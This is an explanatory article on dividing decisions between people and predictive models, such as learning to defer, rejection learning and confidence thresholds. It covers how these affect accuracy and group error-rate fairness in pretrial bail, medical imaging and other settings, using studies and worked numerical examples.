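# Learning when people should follow or be corrected by a predictive model to make decisions fairer

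## People, models and unequal errors

Courts, hospitals, welfare agencies and online platforms often make decisions using both a person's judgement and a statistical model that predicts an outcome from recorded data. Both the person and the model make mistakes, and both can make more mistakes about some groups than about others. Research that took shape in the late 2010s, mostly in machine learning and economics, looks for methods that learn from past cases when to rely on the person, when to rely on the model, and when to show the person the model's prediction. The aim is to make the final decisions more accurate and spread their errors more evenly across groups.

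Pretrial release is among the most studied examples. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, mainly by considering whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. In many places, a risk assessment tool provides the judge with a score and a recommendation. These tools are usually closer to weighted checklists than to complex learned models.

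*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, distinguishes recorded facts available to both the judge and the tool, such as age, charges and criminal history, from things that appear in no database and only the judge can see, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. Noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue, also affects the judge. The tool misses signs of remorse, but unlike judges, it weighs the recorded facts the same way every time. In one comparison that the review summarises, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk, and gave too much weight to the current charge.

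Some judges use their extra information well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city and found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better in both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, the better-performing judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others attached more to demographic factors such as race.

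Both people's and models' errors can also differ by group. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) estimated these errors for judges and a predictive tool, using data on 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia. Among defendants who would have missed court or reoffended, the tool recommended detention for 86.0% of Black defendants and 49.3% of white ones. Among defendants who would have done neither, judges detained 51.4% of Black defendants and 39.7% of white ones.

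These figures are estimates from a statistical model. The county's data did not include what defendants did later, so the researchers treated the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect measurements of a hidden truth, which they inferred from earlier missed court dates, employment, drug history and earlier violent arrests. Their model includes race only as a source of error, so any real difference between the groups that those four factors fail to capture would look like bias. The exact size of the gaps is therefore somewhat uncertain.

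### Who has the last word

Researchers have proposed three ways to divide such decisions between a person and a model. In the first, the model decides every case except those it hands to the person. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) gave the model a third output besides yes and no, called PASS. A yes or no is final, but after a PASS the person decides, often with information the model lacked. Training such a system is called learning to defer.

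A model of this kind should keep a case it is uncertain about if the person would do even worse on it. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented tumours but should still keep those cases if the doctor does even worse. Similarly, if the person treats one group unfairly and the model is less biased, fewer of that group's cases should go to the person. However, this reduces the person's authority, because they are "bypassed entirely" on the cases the model keeps (*Should I stay or should I show?*, 2026). That may be acceptable when filtering fraud, but it is much harder to accept when deciding whether to jail someone.

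Courts use the second arrangement, in which the model only advises and the person decides every case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) analysed a field experiment to see whether a pretrial risk score made judges' own decisions better and fairer. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The designer of an advisory system has different choices from the designer of a deferring one, including what to show people, in which cases to show it, and what to teach them about the model beforehand.

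The two camps disagree about whether advice works at all. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) justifies the first arrangement with evidence that people rely too much on a second opinion when it is wrong, and that advised teams rarely beat both the person and the model working alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of over-reliance in courtrooms, where judges often override the tool. Both findings may hold in their own settings, so a designer would need to know which one applies.

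In the third arrangement, the person decides by default and learned rules override some decisions. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020), in *Augmented Fairness*, built two short sets of if-then rules from a decision-maker's past decisions and a limited number of cases with known correct answers. A case that matches the first set gets a yes, a case that matches only the second gets a no, and in every other case the person's decision stands. In one example, predicting who earns more than $50,000, the rules cut the difference between men's and women's true positive rates (the share of actual high earners correctly identified) from 0.18 to 0.04, while the error rate rose from 0.16 to 0.17. The decision-makers in these tests were simulated by biased classifiers, so the result doesn't show how a real judge would respond to correction.

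The third arrangement resembles the first in that the person decides any case no rule covers, but it starts with an existing decision-maker whom nobody can retrain. Wang and Saar-Tsechansky look for the kinds of case in which that person is biased, then replace as little of the person's decision-making as they can with rules that a human expert can read and vet.

The literature uses "defer" in both directions. In learning to defer, the model defers to the person. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) have the person defer to the model by adopting its answer, and they describe learning to defer as the reverse setting. Both approaches depend on which party is more likely to be right about a given case. In learning to defer, a trained rule makes that judgment, and the person may never see the case. In the work of Mozannar and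 colleagues, the person makes it using what they have learned about the model's strengths, and can still reject an answer that looks wrong. It is clearer to say that a model *passes a case on*, a person *follows* a recommendation, and either party *overrides* the other by replacing its decision.

### Counting errors by group

Comparing the fairness of these arrangements requires a way to count errors. The table shows invented final decisions about 200 defendants, 100 from each of two groups. "Fail" means to miss court or reoffend, and detention counts as the positive decision.

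| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail, detained | 16 | 32 |
| Would fail, released | 4 | 8 |
| Would not fail, detained | 8 | 18 |
| Would not fail, released | 72 | 42 |

Among people who would not fail, the *false positive rate* is the share the court detains. It is 10% in group A (8 of 80) and 30% in group B (18 of 60). Among people who would fail, the *false negative rate* is the share the court releases, and the *true positive rate* is the share it detains. The false negative rate is 20% in both groups (4 of 20 in A and 8 of 40 in B), so the true positive rate is 80% in both.

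Three fairness criteria use these counts. *Demographic parity* requires the same share of positive decisions in each group. The court violates it by detaining 24% of group A and 50% of group B. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity permits careful decisions in one group and careless ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it can rule out perfectly accurate decisions. Here, a court that detained exactly the people who would fail would detain 20% of one group and 40% of the other.

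Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. *Equalized odds* requires both the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in each group. The results in the table don't meet this requirement, because the false positive rates are 10% and 30%. *Equal opportunity* requires only the true positive rate to be the same, and the results meet it, with a rate of 80% in both groups.

These decisions pass equal opportunity only because detention was coded as the positive decision. Hardt and colleagues had in mind decisions in which the positive outcome is the one people want, such as a loan, so that everyone who would repay has the same chance of getting one. In bail, defendants want release. If release is coded as positive, the true positive rate becomes the share of harmless defendants who are released, which is 90% in group A and 70% in group B, so the same decisions fail the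 criterion. A claim that a bail system satisfies equal opportunity therefore means little unless the reader knows which decision was coded as positive.

The criteria can conflict because the groups would fail at different rates. If the court lowered group B's false positive rate to 10%, it would satisfy equalized odds but still detain 38% of group B and 24% of group A. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for risk scores, whether a formula or a group of people assigns them. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups fail at the same rate, scores cannot mean the same thing in each group and also have the same average in each group among people with the same outcome.

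The decisions in the table are right in 162 of 200 cases, but this 81% overall accuracy doesn't show that a harmless defendant from group B faces three times the other group's risk of being jailed needlessly. A useless model can also have high accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. Equal error rates across groups don't guarantee accurate decisions either. A court that detained everybody would have identical error rates in both groups and would therefore satisfy equalized odds. Careful studies therefore report both accuracy and each group's error rates.

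### Why the final decisions are the ones to measure

Most fairness research applies such criteria to a model's output. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) argues that this treats predictions as final decisions, when in practice a person uses the predictions to decide. The paper instead measures disparity in the human decisions. Stevenson and Doleac, who studied risk scores in Virginia sentencing, reached a similar view. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes their warning that removing bias from the scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use".

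The Prince William County estimates show how far apart the two measurements can lie. For defendants who would not fail, the final rate of wrongful detention in a group is the sum of two paths:

wrongful detention rate = *a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *e*

Here *a* is the share of these defendants for whom the tool recommends detention, *d* is the share of those whom judges then detain, and *e* is the share whom judges detain although the tool recommended release. The coefficients that Hochstedler Webb and colleagues report imply that *a* is almost zero for white defendants and about 0.7% for Black defendants, so an auditor who looked only for the tool's false positives would find almost none. But *e* is about 40% for white defendants and 51% for Black defendants, and this difference accounts for nearly all of the final gap in wrongful detention rates. If the tool had produced no false positives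 and judges had otherwise behaved the same way, the wrongful detention rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 51.4% to roughly 51.0%.

In the same data, the tool's detection rates for defendants who would fail differed by almost 37 percentage points between Black and white defendants. The judges' decisions reduced this gap to 12 points, with rates of 88.8% for Black defendants and 76.8% for white defendants, because judges detained many white defendants whom the tool would have released. But the judges also opened another disparity, and neither change is visible in the tool's output.

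Combining a person with a model can therefore make decisions fairer or less fair. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) write in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that a system can reduce bias if it accounts for the biases of both the person and the model, but can make bias worse if it ignores fairness when assigning cases. Madras and colleagues conclude that designers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline, including the person.

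### What a method has to know

Any method that divides decisions between a person and a model depends on the model's errors, the person's errors, and how the person responds to the model. Much of the difference between methods comes from which of these they measure and which they assume.

The model's errors are the easiest to study because anyone with access can rerun the model. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) note in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that one can change a single feature of an applicant and see whether the algorithm's output changes, an experiment with no real equivalent for a human decision-maker. The usual obstacle is missing outcomes, since a court finds out whether a defendant returns to court only if it releases the defendant.

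The person's errors are harder to measure than the model's. A researcher needs decisions the person made without the model, together with the correct answers for the same cases, and ordinary records seldom contain both. In the fraud detection example that Leitão and colleagues use, human analysts might review only 5% of purchases, and those are the hardest ones, so their record is a poor guide to how they would do on the remaining 95%. Learning to defer depends heavily on this information, because choosing which cases to pass to the person requires some estimate of how the person will decide them. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people when one person's record is too small, which works only to the extent that people make similar errors.

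The person's response matters a great deal when the model advises, but hardly at all when it passes a case on without comment. Choosing when to show a prediction requires knowing what the person would do with and without it, so *Should I stay or should I show?* defines its loss over the person's actions in both conditions. Good record-keeping helps because, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors observe, it can show exactly where a person overrode the algorithm. The response may also change over time. Virginia's judges changed their sentencing when risk scores were introduced but later relied on them less, so a response measured at a tool's launch can be out of date a few years later.

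## Training a model to decide or to pass the case on

Researchers built classifiers that could decline to answer long before they developed *learning to defer*. Madras and colleagues trace the idea to C. Chow, who from the 1950s studied the trade-off between a classifier's error rate and the share of cases it refuses. The standard approach, *rejection learning*, penalizes the model by a fixed amount for every refusal, regardless of who decides the case afterwards. At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018, Madras and colleagues presented a method that replaces the fixed penalty with one based on the errors of the person who receives the case.

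### From a fixed cost to the person's errors

Both approaches train a model by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong a decision is. In the simplest version a mistake costs 1 and a correct decision costs 0. Let *s* be 1 if the model passes a case on and 0 if it decides the case itself. Rejection learning adds up the following quantity over all past cases, then looks for the model and the passing-on rule that make the total smallest:

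(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × *γ*

The designer chooses *γ*, the fixed penalty for passing a case on. With the simple loss, the best rule is to pass a case on whenever the model's chance of being wrong exceeds *γ*. At *γ* = 0.1, the model decides only the cases where its chance of being right is at least 90%.

Learning to defer minimises a different sum:

(1 − *s*) × model's loss + *s* × (person's loss + *c*)

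Here *c* is an optional penalty for using the person's time. For each past case, training needs the recorded facts, the correct answer and the person's own decision. Training changes the model and the rule for passing cases on, but treats the person's behaviour as fixed. Even when the person relied on information the model lacks, the model can learn which kinds of recorded case the person tends to get right.

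Madras and colleagues proved that the two sums are equal when the person's loss is the same on every case. If that loss is always *α*, passing a case on adds a constant *α* + *c* to the sum, so rejection learning with *γ* = *α* + *c* has the same objective. A person who never errs has *α* = 0. Rejection learning therefore suits a decision-maker who is equally reliable on every case, and it works badly when the person's errors cluster in certain kinds of case.

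For example, suppose groups A and B are the same size, and every case within a group is equally hard. The model errs on 30% of cases in group A and 35% in group B, while the person errs on 20% in group A and 50% in group B.

| Rule | Error, group A | Error, group B | Overall error | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.05 |
| Person decides everything | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
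| Pass on group B only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Pass on group A only | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.15 |

The model is less sure about group B, so rejection learning with *γ* between 0.30 and 0.35 passes on only group B's cases, which is the least accurate rule in the table. With a lower *γ* it passes on every case, and with a higher *γ* it passes on none. No value of *γ* yields the most accurate rule, because a rule based only on the model's confidence cannot pass on the group the model is surer about and keep the other. Learning to defer compares the two parties' errors within each group, so it passes on group A's cases and reaches an overall error of 0.275.

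That rule also triples the gap between the groups, from 0.05, when the model decides every case, to 0.15. Group B is no worse off, but all of the improvement goes to group A. The loss doesn't include the gap, so a designer who wants to keep it small has to add a term for it.

### The fairness penalty and its weight

Madras and colleagues add a penalty based on equalized odds, computed from the combined decisions. They average the difference between the two groups' false positive rates and the difference between their false negative rates, then multiply the result by a weight, *α*<sub>fair</sub>.

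For the 200 invented defendants in the previous section, the false positive rates differed by 20 percentage points and the false negative rates were equal, so the penalty before weighting is (0.20 + 0) / 2 = 0.10. During training, the method uses probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions so that the penalty changes smoothly as the model changes. For example, a predicted 70% chance of reoffending counts as 0.7 of a false positive if the defendant does not reoffend.

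The weight sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a smaller gap. In the two-group example, suppose the penalty applies to the gap in overall error. The loss is then 0.325 + 0.05*w* if every case is left to the model, where *w* is the weight, and 0.275 + 0.15*w* if group A's cases are passed on. The two are equal at *w* = 0.5. With any larger weight, the loss is lower when every case is left to the model. This shrinks the gap from 0.15 to 0.05, but only because group A's error rises from 0.20 to 0.30, while group B's error doesn't change.

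Full training has a better option because it can also change the model's predictions. Once group A goes to the person, training can focus on group B, and the model may improve there. How much it improves depends on how informative the recorded facts about group B are.

No formula gives the right weight for the fairness penalty, so Madras and colleagues trained models at many weights and plotted accuracy against disparity. They preferred a penalty to a strict requirement of equal rates because it made learning easier, but a penalty does not guarantee any particular result. A court that needed to keep the disparity below five percentage points would have to try different weights until the decisions complied. Later methods build such a limit into the rule.

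### Two ways to train the rule

The simpler way starts with an ordinary classifier that gives each case a score between 0 and 1. Madras and colleagues add two thresholds. A score below the lower threshold means no, a score above the upper one means yes, and cases in between go to a person. An agency could add such thresholds to a model it already uses.

Madras and colleagues fitted a separate pair of thresholds for each of the two groups to encourage fairness. They drew 1,000 random combinations, chose the one with the lowest loss on half of the test data, and measured its performance on the other half. The person's errors affect which thresholds are chosen. If the person does badly on one group, a narrow band between that group's thresholds keeps most of its cases with the model.

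Within a group, however, these thresholds make the choice to decide or pass the case on depend only on the score. If two defendants from the same group both score 0.5, the model passes both cases to the judge, even if the judge is reliable on one kind of case and poor on the other.

The more flexible way trains a neural network with two outputs, a prediction and a probability *π* of passing the case on. The loss for each case becomes an average of the two parties' losses:

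(1 − *π*) × model's loss + *π* × person's loss

If the model's loss on a past case is 0.9 and the person's is 0.2, raising *π* by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.07. Training therefore raises *π* where the person did better and lowers it where the person did worse. Because *π* depends on all the recorded facts, similar new cases get similar values of *π*. After training, the model passes any case with *π* above 0.5 to the person.

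The design comes from the *mixture of experts*, a 1991 method in which a learned gate chooses among several networks trained together. Here one of the experts is a person, whom training cannot change. Madras and colleagues also found it useful to stop the output that decides whether to pass a case on from influencing the prediction during training, so that the model could still predict well on its own.

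The penalty requires each person's group membership only during training, but separate thresholds require it for every new case. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, criticise the method of Madras and colleagues for requiring group membership at the time of decision, when a hospital may not have it. This objection applies more to the thresholds than to the penalty.

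Zhang and colleagues train a specialised model for each group and a gate that uses only the medical image to assign each case to one of these models, the clinician, or a combination of them. In a test on skin images where half the cases were set to go to the models, the gate sent about 35% of all cases to the model for the patient's own sex and 15% to the model for the other sex. The mismatches did limited harm because each model also performed adequately on the other group.

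### Experiments with three simulated decision-makers

Madras and colleagues had difficulty obtaining records of real decisions, so they trained a second classifier to simulate the human decision-maker and gave it a piece of information that the model lacked. One of their two data sets came from the news organisation ProPublica and covers defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. The other, Heritage Health, contains patients' insurance claims, prescriptions and laboratory tests.

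| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Whether a defendant reoffends | Whether a patient's Charlson index, a measure of accompanying illness linked to risk of death, is above zero |
| Groups compared | Black and non-Black defendants | Patients over and under 70 |
| Training and test cases | 7,718 and 3,309 | 46,769 and 20,044 |
| The simulated person's extra information | Whether the defendant reoffended violently | The patient's main condition |
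| Error rate, simulated person | 24% | 16% |
| Error rate, model alone | 29% | 21% |

The error rates in the table are for a person who is more accurate than the model but has no training in fairness. With this person, learning to defer balanced accuracy and disparity (the average gap in false positive and false negative rates) better than rejection learning did. Rejection learning in turn did better than a fair classifier that decided every case. Accuracies on COMPAS ranged from roughly 66% to 78%, so the methods differ by a few percentage points.

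Some of this improvement comes from using a more accurate person, so Madras and colleagues compared models that passed similar shares of cases to the person. Learning to defer still did better than rejection learning, and its advantage was largest among models that handed over many cases. They concluded that most of the benefit was in fairness, since the person already supplied the accuracy.

To simulate a strongly biased decision-maker, the researchers gave the fairness penalty a weight of −0.1 in its training, which rewarded disparity. Learning to defer still did better than rejection learning. Across more than 1,000 runs with different settings, the model tended to pass fewer than 20% of COMPAS cases to the biased person, and it passed on Black and non-Black defendants' cases at different rates. Rejection learning could not adjust this way because its training never uses the person's decisions.

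The third simulated person was inconsistent. The researchers flipped 30% of this person's decisions about defendants below the average age in COMPAS and about men in Heritage Health. Flipping that many decisions would raise a 24% error rate in either subgroup to about 40%. Overall, this person was less accurate than the model, despite having extra information.

Madras and colleagues tested the two-output network with the inconsistent person and no fairness penalty. At every rate of passing cases on, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning. The best combinations were also more accurate than either the person or the model alone. The model achieved this by passing on more cases from the subgroup where the person was reliable and fewer from the subgroup where the person's decisions were flipped. With the fairness penalty, rejection learning did little better than a classifier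 that decided every case.

Higher overall accuracy could have come with lower accuracy for a small group, so the researchers also measured accuracy for the worst-served of four subgroups. They divided COMPAS defendants by race and age, and Heritage Health patients by age and sex. The most accurate models trained by learning to defer also had the highest accuracy for the worst-served subgroup. On COMPAS, that subgroup's accuracy was still only between about 60% and 68%. The comparison keeps only the best run at each level of subgroup accuracy, so it shows what good settings can achieve more than how a typical run performs.

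### Better training objectives

Later researchers kept the basic idea but found faults in the 2018 method's training. Counting mistakes directly gives a loss that jumps between 0 and 1, which gradient-based training cannot minimise, so researchers use a smooth substitute. A good substitute is *consistent*, meaning that minimising it gives the rule with the fewest mistakes, provided there is unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that their version of the mixture loss for more than two answers is not consistent.

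They also showed the mixture loss failing in a test on photographs from ten categories, where a simulated expert was perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. The model trained with this loss never passed a case to the expert. During training, the model's loss on the training photographs fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, which made keeping every case look better than it was.

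Mozannar and Sontag treat passing on as one more possible answer. Their model divides a total probability of 1 among the ordinary answers and "pass", and the loss for each past case is:

−log(probability of the correct answer) − *r* × log(probability of "pass")

Here *r* is 1 if the person was right about that case and 0 otherwise. Assigning probability to the correct answer lowers the loss in every case, but assigning it to "pass" lowers the loss only when the person was right. At the minimum loss, "pass" gets the highest probability exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

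In the two-group example, the model is right about a group A case with probability 0.70 and the person with probability 0.80. The trained outputs would be 0.70/1.80 = 0.39 for the better answer, 0.30/1.80 = 0.17 for the other answer and 0.80/1.80 = 0.44 for "pass". The output for "pass" is the largest, so the model passes the case on. For group B the outputs are 0.43, 0.23 and 0.33, so the model decides. These choices match the most accurate rule in the table, which has a gap of 0.15.

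A single network that learns both tasks also needs less data than two separate ones, which is useful because suitable records are scarce. One alternative is to train a classifier without regard to the person, train a second model to predict when the person is right, and then compare the two. With 2,000 training photographs, this alternative reached 62% accuracy, while the single network, trained with the new loss, reached 70%.

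Joint training also lets the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a majority group that the person judges perfectly and a smaller group that a simple model could learn. A model trained on everyone fits neither group well, but one that leaves the majority to the person can learn the smaller group. In 200 similar simulated data sets, joint training made the combined decisions 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than the separate approach did.

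*Who Should Predict?* notes that a specialised classifier may have high error on the cases it passes on. If a staff shortage later forced an agency to let the model decide every case, it would be deciding cases from the group it used to pass to a person, which it had never learned to judge.

Mozannar and Sontag's loss contains no fairness term, and one of their experiments shows that combining a classifier with a person can produce a larger gap in error rates between groups than either produces alone. They used 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and compared tweets in African-American English with other tweets. The false positive rate was the share of harmless tweets flagged as hateful or offensive. It differed between the two kinds of tweet by 0.226 for the classifier alone and by 0.03 for a simulated moderator who was right 90% of the time on both. When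 the separate approach combined the classifier and the moderator, the gap was 0.449.

A combined gap can exceed both parties' own gaps because the rule chooses which cases each party decides. But with a moderator who was less accurate on the other tweets and had a gap of 0.084, the combined gap fell to 0.151, below the classifier's own. The gap was not significantly smaller with the new loss than with the separate approach. Mozannar and Sontag suggest that fairness constraints would be easier to add with joint training, since the classifier can adapt, but they did not test this.

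Another weakness is that consistency assumes a fully flexible model, while scarce data often calls for simple ones, such as a linear classifier with a linear rule for passing cases on. *Who Should Predict?* proves that even when a perfect pair of this kind exists, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof relies on the standard assumption that two classes of computational problems, NP and RP, differ.

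The paper offers two ways around this obstacle. One is an exact algorithm that writes every past case into a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole-number values, and searches for the pair with the fewest mistakes. It works on data sets of moderate size, but its running time grows quickly with the number of cases. The other is a new smooth loss:

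−log(probability of the correct answer + *r* × probability of "pass")

If the person was right, the model can put all its probability on "pass" without penalty under the new smooth loss. The 2020 loss would still penalise it heavily for giving the correct answer no probability. In one artificial problem, the lowest possible error was 7.5%. The exact algorithm reached 11.2%, the new smooth loss 17.8% and the 2020 loss 21.4%.

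The exact algorithm can also include one extra fairness constraint, which requires the combined decisions to have the same overall error rate in each group. This is weaker than equalized odds, because two groups can have the same overall error rate even if the errors are mostly wrongful detentions in one group and mostly wrongful releases in the other. The paper reports accuracy and the share of cases the model decides, but no results for the fairness constraint.

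Other researchers have proposed more losses for the same problem, including versions for several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that some of these versions are not guaranteed to find a perfect solution within a restricted class of models, even when one exists and there is only one expert. These guarantees concern the total penalty for mistakes, and a model can minimize that total while leaving a large gap between groups.

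### What simulated people cannot show

The simulated judge in the COMPAS experiments knew whether a defendant would later reoffend violently, which no real judge could know and which is part of the outcome the model is trying to predict. For defendants who did, the simulated judge was certain to be right. A real judge's extra information is much less reliable and can mislead. The experiments therefore show that the method can find and use such an advantage, but not that real judges have one.

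A simulated person also makes decisions in the same way after the model is introduced. A real caseworker who received only the cases that a model passed on would see a different and perhaps harder mix of cases, and might reason differently knowing that the model had not decided them. The 2018 data sets also include a correct answer for every case, which a court's own records cannot provide.

Recent work has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on four sets of medical images using artificial clinicians that made errors at random and had fixed accuracies, mostly 95% or 98%. They say this is not a complete model of real clinical behaviour. Their comparison includes a version of the 2018 method and a fair classifier called FairDi, which was trained without any reference to clinicians. They scored methods higher for accuracy and lower for differences between groups, averaging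 over different amounts of clinician involvement.

On skin images, the 2018 method scored 93.6 and FairDi scored 95.6. On mammograms, the 2018 method scored 88.6 and FairDi scored 87.6. Their scores were almost equal on two sets of chest X-rays. Zhang and colleagues' system scored highest on all four datasets. So even with artificial clinicians, adding a fairness penalty to learning to defer did not reliably beat training a fair classifier first and bringing in the clinician afterwards.

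*Who Should Predict?* also tested seven methods on predictions that real people had made about 1,000 COMPAS defendants. The methods' accuracy ranged from 66.2% to 68.2%. The mixture loss from 2018 scored 66.3%, and a simple rule that passed cases to the person based only on the model's confidence scored 67.8%. Each test used only about 200 defendants, so these differences are too small to rank the methods. Modelling the person's errors did not clearly improve accuracy here, although it did with simulated people.

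## When passing on uncertain cases widens the gap between groups

The simplest rule in use, like rejection learning, passes a case on whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI and brain scans, gives the example of a mammography model that handles the cases where its confidence is high and leaves the rest to radiologists. Leitão and colleagues credit the rule with substantial gains in real use. But those gains are averages, and the same threshold can make a model's decisions worse for a particular group.

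### Confident mistakes

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this on five data sets in which a shortcut usually leads to the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then misses fluid in patients without a tube, some of whom have not yet been diagnosed or treated. The other shortcuts were gender for predicting hair colour, background for the type of bird, mentions of Christianity for whether a comment is toxic, and negation words for whether one sentence follows from another.

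The researchers defined each group by both the true answer and the shortcut. Blond men, for instance, were one group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 celebrity photographs used for training. Everyone in a group has the same true answer, so in a yes-or-no task the group's accuracy is its true positive or true negative rate. Differences in these rates between groups are the kind that equalized odds forbids.

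Jones and colleagues trained ordinary models without group labels, then raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy on the cases each model still decided. Average accuracy rose on all five data sets. On the celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the threshold rose. On birds, X-rays and comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On sentence pairs, it rose slowly. When the model decided only half of the cases, accuracy had risen from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them had grown from 12 to 20 percentage points.

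The researchers compared the real threshold with a calculated baseline that kept the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, but chosen at random without regard to group. The worst-served groups had substantially lower accuracy under the real threshold.

The gap widens because of how correct and incorrect predictions are spread over the model's confidence. A threshold removes unsure cases of both kinds, so accuracy on the remaining cases depends on the ratio of confident correct predictions to confident mistakes. The table shows invented results for 100 people in each of two groups.

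| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 60 | 15 |
| Unsure and right | 25 | 25 |
| Unsure and wrong | 10 | 35 |
| Confident and wrong | 5 | 25 |
| Accuracy if the model decides every case | 85% | 40% |
| Accuracy on confident cases only | 92.3% | 37.5% |

Here the threshold raises accuracy for the two groups combined from 62.5% to 71.4% but lowers it in group B. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a wide family of symmetric distributions including the bell curve, accuracy in a group rises steadily with the threshold if the model starts above 50% accuracy there, and falls steadily if it starts below 50%.

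A group above 50% can still drop further behind the others. If the model's error rate in one group is three times the rate elsewhere, that group would need at least three times as many borderline cases, relative to its size, as other groups for the threshold to serve it as well as the random selection. In the researchers' simulations, groups rarely met this condition.

These results cover only the cases the model keeps, and the combined accuracy of the model and the person who decides the rest can be quite different. In the table, the model passes on 35 cases from group A and 60 from group B. If the person is right about 80% of them in both groups, the combined accuracy is 88% in group A and 63% in group B, which narrows the gap from 45 points to 25. If the same person were right about only 40% of the cases passed on from group B, the combined accuracy there would be 39%, and the gap would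 widen to 49 points. Even a person who made no mistakes could not raise group B's accuracy above 75%, because the model is confident in 25 wrong predictions and does not pass those cases on.

Jones and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the model before adding a threshold. They retrained it with *group distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss. The retrained model's accuracy was more even across groups, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst-served group on every data set, roughly as fast as the random selection did. The method requires group labels for the training data, which many organisations don't have.

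### Tests on newer models

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) repeated the bird test with three models released between 2021 and 2023 that classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions, and tried two sets of descriptions with each. With the simple labels "waterbird" and "landbird", one model's overall error fell from 37.2% to 34.7% as the share of images it decided dropped from about 90% to 70%, but its error in the worst group rose from 73.0% to 78.6%. With descriptions naming 200 species, its worst-group error fell from 30.0% to 21.4%.

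All six combinations of model and descriptions fit the 50% rule. Worst-group error rose in the three combinations where it was above 50% and fell in the three where it was below.

The models also passed on some groups' images far more often than others'. With the species descriptions and a target of deciding 80% of images, the share of images decided in the lowest group was 13 to 22 points below the average. A different confidence score cut this shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised overall error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second set of photographs, the same score raised error in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Both tests grouped images by background or setting, and Sahoo and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about people from these groups.

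Studies of language models give more direct reason for concern about effects on people. *Calibrated?* (2026) added irrelevant details about a patient's sexual orientation or religion to medical questions. Most models became less accurate, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, even where accuracy barely changed. GPT-5.1 was less sensitive than the others to combinations of these details. According to the paper, a confidence threshold could then miss errors or pass on too many cases. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) tested six models on sentences with gendered pronouns and found that Gemma-2's confidence was the least reliable. Both findings are about confidence, and the effect on a patient would also depend on what the doctor did with the cases passed on.

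A rule that limits each group's error rate can still treat groups unequally. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps every group's error below a set limit but gives fewer answers to groups on which the model errs more often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that confidence thresholds disadvantage small subgroups most, since there is little data on them. Its alternative withholds a prediction only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both a yes and a no.

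### Withholding decisions to equalise error rates

A model can also pass cases on for a reason unrelated to doubt. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) passed cases on to make the remaining ones alike across groups. They wanted to equalise four measures: the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the *positive predictive value* (the share of people given a positive prediction who turn out to be positive) and the *negative predictive value* (the share of people given a negative prediction who turn out to be negative). An imperfect model that decides every case cannot equalise all four when groups have different rates of the outcome.

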